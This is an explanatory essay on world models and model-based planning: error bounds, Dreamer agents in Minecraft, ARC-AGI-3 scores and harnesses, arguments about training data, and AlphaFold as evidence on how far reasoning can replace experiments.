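An agent that corrects its errors as it goes can still make a bad move that does damage before any feedback arrives. With model-based planning, the agent can catch some of its mistakes by testing actions in a model of the world first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and use them to compare actions without trying each one. Around 1990, Richard Sutton turned this idea into a computer program called Dyna, which acted, learned a model from the results and planned with that model in a single loop.

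### The planning loop

Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a box to a marked spot. It could learn a model and then use model predictive control, planning again after every push:

1. The robot pushes the box around for a while and learns to predict where a given push will move it.
2. Before its next move, it imagines 1,000 different sequences of ten pushes. For each sequence, it predicts the result of one push, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, and so on.
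3. It picks the sequence that leaves the imagined box closest to the spot, but carries out only the first push.
4. It looks at where the real box went.
5. It plans again from there, and adds the result to the data its model learns from.

The robot simulates 10,000 pushes for each real one, but no amount of simulation will reveal that somebody has just spilled oil on the floor.

Searching before every move can also be slow. As Zhu explains, an agent can instead practise in its model and learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent can then act without searching.

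### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot's model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single wrong prediction ruins the plan. A 100-step plan then has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of having no wrong predictions. If the robot looks again every ten steps, the chance for each ten-step stretch is about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

Looking lets the robot plan the next stretch from wherever the box has ended up, so a mistake does much less harm. The predictions are no better than before, and the chance of ten good stretches in a row is still 37%. But if the robot can repeat a stretch that went wrong, it will need about 11 stretches on average instead of ten. Looking doesn't help if the robot can't recover from the mistake, for example because the box has fallen down a stairwell.

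The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, describes how such errors affect the value of a plan. Suppose an agent can earn up to one point per step for H steps. The lemma limits how far the score it expects from its model can be from the score it would really get on average:

error ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

Here ε_R is the largest error the model can make in the points for a single step, and ε_T is the largest total difference between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the true ones. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcome, ε_T is 0.02, because one outcome has 1% too little and another has 1% too much.

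The last term grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a plan roughly quadruples the possible error. A longer plan gives the model more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can make the points wrong for every later step. Mistakes about the points themselves only add up from one step to the next, so they matter less in a long plan.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original formula is too pessimistic about long plans, because it keeps adding new errors after the plan has already gone wrong. If the model makes no mistakes about points, their version is

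error ≤ H − (2/ε_T) × [1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H]

For a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the two formulas give these limits:

| Steps in the plan | Chance that every step goes as predicted | Largest error in points, original formula | Largest error in points, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 13% | 199 | 113 |

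Beyond 200 steps, the original formula allows an error larger than the highest possible score, so it tells the planner nothing.

These are worst cases, and real errors may shrink by themselves. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) classifies cases by how much each step multiplies an existing error. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of up to one millimetre. If each step also halves the old error, as when a ball settles into the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds two millimetres. If old errors stay the same size, the total can reach 100 millimetres after 100 steps. In a chaotic system, old errors grow, and if they grow by 10% a step, the total can reach about 138 metres after 100 steps.

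In practice, the useful planning distance can be very short. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on imagined sequences of one to five steps, using models that predict one step at a time. On most tasks, the agents did best with one or two steps. A model that predicts a whole sequence at once partly avoids this problem because it doesn't feed its predictions back into itself. *World Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to start many short imagined sequences from situations the agent has been in.

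Better models can make longer imagined sequences usable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) did this by training 100 models side by side, instead of the five used in an earlier method, and by changing how each model scales its internal signals. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robots that practised in a learned model did better with longer imagined sequences, at least over the lengths tested, possibly because a longer sequence is more likely to reach the goal and give the robot a success to learn from. The same paper also ran three models forward for 100 steps, and one of the rival models produced badly corrupted pictures by the end.

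### How a planner exploits its model's mistakes

The simulation lemma covers a fixed way of acting, but a planner chooses among many and tends to choose the ones its model is wrong about. Suppose a delivery robot's model treats a glass door as an open passage. Even if the model is right about the rest of the building, the planner picks the route through the door because it looks shortest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation and warns that it can get worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model.

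More planning can make an agent overconfident. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring plan out of ten will seem about 1.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 plans the gap grows to about 3.2 points, and with a million to about 4.9. This does no harm when every plan is equally good, but it does when the most overrated plans are bad ones, such as walking into glass.

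Lobel and Parr put a limit on this loss too. An agent that follows the best plan according to its model can fall short of the truly best plan by at most twice the error in their formula. But the formula assumes that the model is about equally reliable everywhere, and a model learned from recordings usually isn't. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for such models, which adds the plan's departure from the recorded behaviour as a second source of error.

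Designers therefore often penalise plans that stray too far from familiar behaviour. They also train several models on the same data and distrust any plan for which the models' predictions differ. Comparing predictions catches many mistakes, but all the models may predict a clear path through the glass door if nobody in the recordings ever touched it.

A cautious trial would expose the mistake at once. Exploitation can even be useful in the planning loop, because it sends the robot to places where its model is wrong and a new observation will teach it the most. An agent that has to learn everything before it acts can't correct its model this way.

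### Diamonds in Minecraft

Two AI agents from Google DeepMind had to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools in a randomly generated world. One agent learned from its own trials and the other from recordings. To get a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of other items, including wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one.

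*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described Dreamer 3, a program that learned by playing. One part learned to predict the results of an action, another learned to judge how promising a situation was, and a third learned to choose actions. The third part trained only on imagined sequences of 16 steps, less than a second of game time. Dreamer could still pursue distant goals because the second part estimated what would happen after each sequence ended.

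Dreamer 3 learned to play Minecraft without human recordings, and every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of its own play. At 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of game time, although training took nine days on one graphics processor. This result doesn't measure how often a copy succeeded per game. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a key, and the researchers made this easier.

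Hafner and colleagues also found that Dreamer could learn from less play when it used more computing power. In tests on two other games, larger versions needed fewer steps to learn a task, as did versions that trained on each recorded step more often. This supports the view that more thought can reduce the number of trials, though Dreamer still needed a great many.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that never played Minecraft while it was learning. It learned from recordings of 2,541 hours of play by paid human contractors, including every key press and mouse movement. From these recordings it built a world model and learned to imitate the players, then improved by practising in the model. To stop it from exploiting the model's mistakes, the researchers penalised behaviour that strayed too far from what it had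 learned by imitation.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 that only imitated the recorded players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got further than making sticks.

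Dreamer 4, which practiced inside its world model, succeeded more often and more quickly than a version that had the same world model but only imitated the players. Its advantage was larger for harder items. So an agent can get more out of a fixed set of recordings by thinking about them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

But Dreamer 4 avoided its own trial and error by learning from recordings full of other people's. At 20 steps a second, those 2,541 hours come to about 183 million steps, nearly twice as many as Dreamer 3 took. The researchers also helped Dreamer 4 plan by telling it which item to pursue next. The comparison isn't exact, since the two agents played under different rules, but it gives no reason to think that Dreamer 4 needed less experience overall.

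A person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best rival model, five worked, and structures that the player had never built often appeared. But Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else.

### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a world model if it reliably reaches many different goals that take many steps. The choices of such an agent contain enough information to reconstruct how its surroundings respond to its actions. For these agents, the proof rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent could simply react to what it senses.

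In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. For example, suppose only a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The observer asks it to push the door 100 times and to aim either for at most k openings or for more than k. The robot must signal its choice before it starts. A capable robot will pick the more likely goal, so if the door opens 70% of the time, its choice will switch when k is near 70. The observer can recover a complete model by repeating this for every situation and action.

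The theorem also says how accurate the model must be. Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and n the largest number of sub-goals in the tasks the agent can handle. If its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below that of the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about seven percentage points. With 100 times as many sub-goals, it falls to 0.7 points. For rare events, the formula allows a much larger error relative to the event's probability. If something happens 1% of the time, an agent with the same δ and n = 101 could be off by 1.5 points, so it might not know that the event can happen. A very capable agent could therefore still overlook an unusual failure.

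Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions. They trained agents on records of random moves, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. The world models recovered from the agents' choices became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no world model.

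*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds the agent can't fully see. This version requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that far fewer goals are enough to recover the model from an agent that doesn't choose at random.

The extension to partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds. Its goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has. The agent also has unlimited time, so it can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. Cifuentes says the result might no longer hold if the agent had to be quick, or if the goals concerned only what it could observe.

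Neither version of the theorem requires the agent to have learned its model in any particular way. The model could come from the agent's own trials, from recordings of other people's trials, or from rules written by a programmer, as in chess. The theorem therefore doesn't support Kelly's view that results come only through trial and error. It also doesn't show that an agent could build the model by thought alone, and it sets no limit on how many trials the agent needs. Tests that use unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, are designed to measure that number.

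The theorem shows that an agent can't make up for ignorance of its surroundings by being clever, at least if it has to succeed at many long tasks. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, an agent will have to learn some of it by acting, which can go only as fast as real-world events allow. But an agent that already has an accurate model can in principle use it to plan for a new goal without new trials.

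### From simulation to real robots

People can also write a world model by hand, as engineers do when they build a simulator from the laws of mechanics. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The researchers didn't know exactly how slippery the cube was or how the joints would behave, so they varied these details between practice runs, and the hand had to learn movements that worked across the whole range. The real hand then solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones.

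Varying the simulator's details helps only with differences from reality that the researchers have thought of. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues dealt with other differences. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy athletic movements, such as jumps, and then had it attempt them in the real world. From the recordings, they learned a correction that made the simulator behave more like the real robot, and they trained the robot again in the corrected simulator. It then followed the movements more accurately. Most of the robot's practice took place in simulation, but the researchers needed real trials to find the simulator's errors.

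*V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta, relied on recordings instead of a simulator. The researchers trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model then controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. It chose movements by predicting which would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The robots picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, which is far from reliable, but they had not practiced the task.

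*SkyJEPA* (2026) trained a world model in simulation and used it to control real, small four-rotor drones without further training. When the model relied on its own earlier predictions instead of receiving the true state at every step, its errors increased much less than those of the comparison model. The paper attributes this to predicting a compact summary of the drone's situation instead of every measurement directly.

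### Does simulation need real data?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that such methods can take AI far beyond people. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he points out that a program that wins at chess on a digital board has won a real game, while a program that drives well in a simulator has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving on the road. How well its skill carries over to the road depends on how realistic the simulator is, and making it realistic takes data from the road.

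Lee's main example is Waymo. By 2021, its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The company used the real-world driving to check and improve the simulator. But when Lee wrote, its cars still had trouble with unusual traffic and directions from police officers. He argues that Waymo would have to simulate an officer's brain to simulate the officer accurately.

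He thinks other tasks are even harder. If China wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan, the AI could run war games on a computer but couldn't check them with practice invasions. It also couldn't deduce from first principles where Taiwan's troops were or how high their morale was.

Rockets involve fewer people, but a simulator has to leave out most of what happens inside a rocket, and engineers need to know how rockets fail before they can decide what to leave out. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who don't already know this will probably neither design the tank for it nor include it in the simulator.

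In his article, Lee answers a reader, Isaac King, who argued that the real world follows simple physical rules, so an AI could simulate it and learn from the simulation. Lee grants that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough for the skill to carry over to the real world, as it did with the Rubik's Cube. But he thinks making one that good gets exponentially harder as tasks become more complex.

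The best reply is that a simulator does need real data, but the data need not come from the task itself. In one test, Dreamer 4 was trained on all 2,541 hours of video but was given the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of them. On a scale where a model trained with no actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%, it scored 85% to 100% at predicting the results of actions, depending on the measure. It also did fairly well in two regions of the game for which it had video but no actions. The robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* are better evidence, because they worked in the real world. If this approach keeps improving, an agent might learn most of what it needs from existing video and use its own trials only to learn how its actions affect the world.

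*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* partly agrees with both arguments. It starts from the premise that the variety of the training data limits what a world model can do, and that more computing power only helps the model approach that limit. This supports Lee. But the paper considers internet video the only source with enough variety, and most of that video already exists. It also warns that the recordings may contain no examples of the most important events, such as rare and dangerous failures.

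Lee's point about the officer's brain is too strong. Drivers understand a raised hand without simulating anyone's neurons, and a model can learn to do the same from enough recordings of officers and traffic. Waymo has also improved since Lee wrote his article, and it began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. This doesn't refute him, because the company had collected many more real miles by then.

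His argument is stronger for the rocket. Video of past launches may teach an agent about sloshing fuel, but not about a fault that first appears in a new design. To find such faults, engineers still have to fire an engine on a test stand or shake a full tank, although a good simulator can help them choose which tests to run.

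## How few trials an agent needs

Engineers can use a good simulator to choose which tests to run, but not to determine how few they need. That number depends heavily on what they already know. An agent may need very few trials on a new task because it has learned from an enormous number of earlier trials, so it helps to count training trials separately from those on the task itself.

### From 38 days to two hours

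In 2015, DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the picture on the screen. It practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, while the professional tester it was compared with practised for about two hours. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which practised each of 26 games for 100,000 moves, or just under two hours of playing time. Its median score across those games was 109% of the human score.

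EfficientZero learned more from each real move partly by planning. Before each one, it tried about 50 continuations in a world model it had learned, for a total of about five million simulated moves alongside 100,000 real ones. Harder games still took far more play. For example, Dreamer 3 played Minecraft for 1,400 hours.

The two hours aren't quite comparable, because EfficientZero started each game with no prior knowledge, while people already expect ladders to be for climbing and spikes to hurt. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by redrawing a simple game so that players couldn't recognise its objects or guess what they were for. People took under two minutes to finish the original and over 20 minutes for the most heavily disguised version.

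### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, is the best-known attempt to count only the trials an agent needs on a new task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo key, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

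The benchmark's designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player can rely only on very general ideas, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. The grid doesn't change while the player thinks, and thinking doesn't count towards the score. The benchmark therefore comes close to measuring how far thought can replace trials, at least in games.

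If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as people scores 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. But the foundation stops official runs at five times the human number to save money, so the lowest possible score for finishing a level in those runs is 4%.

Ten people tried each game, and h is the median number of actions taken by those who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A middling score can therefore come from solving few levels or from using many extra actions.

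An agent also gets limited credit for beating people. The paper's formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132% for a level, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. This discrepancy only affects how much a quick level can offset a slow one, because a game's score can't exceed 100% or the weighted share of levels the agent finished.

The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. A typical person would score well below 100%, since many testers gave up and half of those who finished a level were slower than the median. OpenAI estimates from the playing records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

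### The results in 2026

When the benchmark came out, the best of the leading AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 games that the foundation keeps for testing such models. A much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a trial contest the year before, by learning which actions changed the picture and then trying a great many of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

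Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long. The foundation ran Astra on both, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

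| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum more than tripled its score. This is about the most direct evidence available that extra thinking can save trials. The cost of the run also fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, probably because Astra wasted fewer moves. That is still about $475 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester.

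Oddly, the score with no reasoning was twice the score with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason in private thinks in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score.

People who cite these results often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says that it uses documented features that any developer can call. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter seems better for finding out how few trials an agent needs, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking.

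With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reports that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have worked it out, to play about as efficiently as people. Its researchers hadn't expected this. Before the launch, they thought an AI able to solve the games might still need much more exploration than a person.

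Astra's notes help explain how it managed with so few moves. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test, where it could also run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra used the same planning loop as the warehouse robot, but wrote its world model as a program.

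### Remembering what failed

OpenAI had looked into the effect of memory in July, after Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see a list of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

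The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history can hold only about 42 screens.

When the researchers kept Sol's reasoning and had the model summarise old history instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change, so outsiders can't tell which helped more. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, although Astra's results on the two harnesses later supported the same conclusion.

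A player learns more from a failed move if it remembers the idea the move was meant to test. Suppose a player thinks that carrying a yellow piece will open a grey wall, walks into the wall with the piece and gets nowhere. If the player remembers the idea, that one action rules it out. If it remembers only that it moved up and nothing happened, the move looks like a slip, and the player may use several more actions to test the same idea. A very good reasoner could often reconstruct the idea from the list of moves, but it would have to do so before every action.

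Losing old results does more lasting damage. An ideal reasoner can find the right rule among 1,000 with ten yes-or-no tests. If it remembers only its last five results, and nothing it concluded from earlier ones, it can't narrow the list below about 31 rules (1,000/2⁵), however many tests it runs. It would seem to need endless trials, even though it had already seen enough results to identify the rule.

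So part of what people took for poor learning in the spring of 2026 was forgetting. But better memory doesn't explain everything, since Astra scored eight times as high as Sol even on the Standard harness, where both lost their private reasoning.

A harness can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. The foundation's paper describes a harness built by Duke University researchers who had seen three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' experience with the games replaced some of the model's trials, but only where it applied.

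ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many such systems, with self-reported scores. In one of them, DreamTeam, six agents work together to build a world model as a program and revise it during play. It scored 38.1% on the public games in May, when the leading models on their own still scored below 1% on the private ones. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia later enabled Claude Opus 5 to finish every level. Neither result measures what a model could do alone, but an agent at work can use any harness its owner chooses.

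### Reasons for doubt

The format was public before the newer models came out. The foundation released three games in July 2025 and had released 25 by March 2026, so a company could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. In that case, Astra would have used few actions partly because it had already played games like these.

Something like this seems to have happened with the foundation's earlier benchmarks, which used coloured grids that the models received as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes Google's Gemini 3 calling 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct code, though its instructions hadn't mentioned colours. The designers responded by making the private games differ from the public ones in their rules as well as their layouts. That makes memorised solutions useless, but training on a wide range of similar games might still help, just as people get better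 at new puzzle games by playing many others. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way.

The public games are a weaker test than the private ones. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) claims that mindless strategies, such as pressing one key repeatedly, can solve all 25 public games, which seems exaggerated. Many of the shortcuts rely on a software fault, Liew's own random player solved none of the five games it tried, and the leading models scored very badly on these games for months. Still, the faults are a good reason to treat Sol's rise to 38.3% as a comparison between two settings rather than a precise measure of its ability.

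A larger doubt is how much the games resemble other tasks. A failed move uses up only one action, and the player can undo it or restart the level. The games contain no chance, so pressing a key once shows what it does in that situation. By contrast, even a well-designed drug trial needs many patients, because their responses vary. The games also give results immediately.

The designers also made sure that an ordinary person could finish each game in about 20 minutes, so every game has rules that someone can guess from a few dozen observations. The rules behind a real-world problem may not be that easy to guess. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and openness of the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

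### The data behind the skill

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI models don't learn much more efficiently than they did a few years ago. He thinks they have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better data. To teach a model a skill such as polishing a Word document, a company hires hundreds of experts or more to write examples and marking schemes. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, and training reinforces the attempts that worked.

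Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, whereas a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though at 10 trillion tokens, the low end of his range, it is about 50,000-fold. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as preparation.

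Patel's evidence about particular skills is weaker. Job advertisements show that companies buy a great deal of expert data, but a model might be able to learn the skill from less. A company might pay for the last 90% of the examples only to make the model slightly more reliable. Patel also argues that data must be driving progress because freely available models trail the best ones by only about four months, and data is easier to copy than training methods. But methods also spread, through published papers and employees who change jobs.

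Patel rejects the common reply that evolution did the equivalent of training for us. He says the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store what a model learns in training. (At two bits per letter, it holds closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Others point out that children also see, touch and hear the world. He grants that this sensory input might add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but notes that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

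Another reply is that larger models learn more from each example. Patel's answer uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. When a company divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, the A term is about 0.82 times the B term. Making the model infinitely large would remove the A term, so the B term could become 1.82 times as large without increasing the loss. The company could then cut its data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far less than 50,000.

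The calculation is right, but it applies to a model learning from scratch to predict the next word, which people do much worse than models. A person who has read 200 million words has learned to do other things, but hasn't reached a model's loss with less data. The formula also doesn't cover how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new.

Patel's strongest argument is about new skills. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas models need vast amounts of data for each extra skill, even after their basic training. But a model can also learn from material it reads while working, without further training. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model then translated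 about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the grammar explanations, but a few thousand examples is still very little data.

People may also need less data because they choose it. Suppose someone is trying to find a hidden point on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length, and learns after each guess whether the point lies to the left or right. They need ten guesses if they choose where to guess, but about 2,000 if the guesses are placed at random. The essayist Gwern considers this explanation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and grants that in theory it could account for the whole gap. He doubts that it does, because the things children choose to explore don't seem very informative. In ARC-AGI-3, the AI chooses its own moves, so an agent that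 learned slowly from other people's text could still learn quickly there.

Patel's argument and Astra's results are compatible, because Patel mostly counts the trials in training and the foundation counts those on a new task. If training takes P practice attempts, the model later handles M tasks, and each needs n trials of its own, then the average is

trials per task = P/M + n

Ten billion practice attempts spread over a billion tasks add only ten attempts to each task. Patel similarly says that companies can train models very inefficiently and still profit, because they then use the results of that training in billions of sessions. This works only where models can practise, and Reed objected that most jobs offer no data to practise on.

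For an agent facing an unfamiliar problem, n is the number that matters, but a low n in one field doesn't guarantee a low n in another. It would help to know how n grows as tasks become less like the training data. The method ARC-AGI-3's designers used to compare games could be adapted for this. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Comparing the private games with a model's training data in the same way would show how new the games were to the model, but only the company that trained it could do that.

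## Evidence from biology, chemistry and medicine

Laboratories and hospitals are a harder test of how far thinking can replace trials than ARC-AGI-3 is, because a biologist may wait weeks for a result that turns out to be noise. The trials are also easy to miscount, because an AI that solves a problem without new experiments may be relying on thousands of experiments that other people ran earlier.

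### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. Since 1971, scientists have shared their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which started with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Measuring all of those again would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 each.

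In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about the width of an atom, and the next best team's was nearly three times as large. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for over 200 million proteins. People who expected an AI to work out within hours how proteins fold, an idea Kelly had mocked, were nearly right. AlphaFold predicts the finished shape, which is what most biologists wanted, but not the steps by which the chain folds into it.

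DeepMind published about 200 million AlphaFold predictions, or about 1,200 for every measured structure in the archive. Nobody would have measured most of those proteins, so AlphaFold saved far fewer than 200 million experiments. The saving is clearer in single cases. For about ten years, the biologist Andrei Lupas had the X-ray data needed to determine one protein's structure but couldn't interpret them. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, his team determined the structure in half an hour.

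People who think reasoning can replace experiments can fairly claim AlphaFold as a success, because a protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape. They can also say that the archive held more data than the task required. In 2022, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold and trained it on random parts of the archive. About 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the training data, were enough to reach most of its accuracy. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people waste evidence, although nobody could have known in advance how little data would be enough.

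But AlphaFold learned the shapes from measured examples rather than deriving them from the physics of atoms. It also uses the results of evolution, a much older process of trial and error, by comparing each protein with relatives from other species that geneticists have sequenced. The comparison helps because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. When a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply.

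AlphaFold's predictions are also less reliable than measurements. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and found that the parts predicted with the highest confidence had roughly twice the error of measured structures. About a tenth of these high-confidence predictions were badly wrong. Laboratories still add well over 10,000 measured structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, partly because microscopes have improved and partly because a good prediction makes a measurement easier to interpret.

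AlphaFold shows that an AI can do without a new experiment when people have already done a very large number of similar ones and published the results in a standard form. Biologists have few other archives like that, and nobody has a record of how 170,000 different drugs affected patients, for example.

### What choosing well is worth

An AI can also reach a result with fewer experiments by choosing better ones. To measure the reduction, researchers need to know how many experiments another method would have taken.

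In 2004, Ross King and colleagues used a robot to work out what certain yeast genes do by growing mutants on different nutrients and seeing which ones survived. When the robot's software chose the most informative experiments, the work cost about a hundredth as much as when it chose at random, and a third as much as when it always chose the cheapest experiment. Some nutrients cost far more than others, so the number of experiments probably fell by less than the cost.

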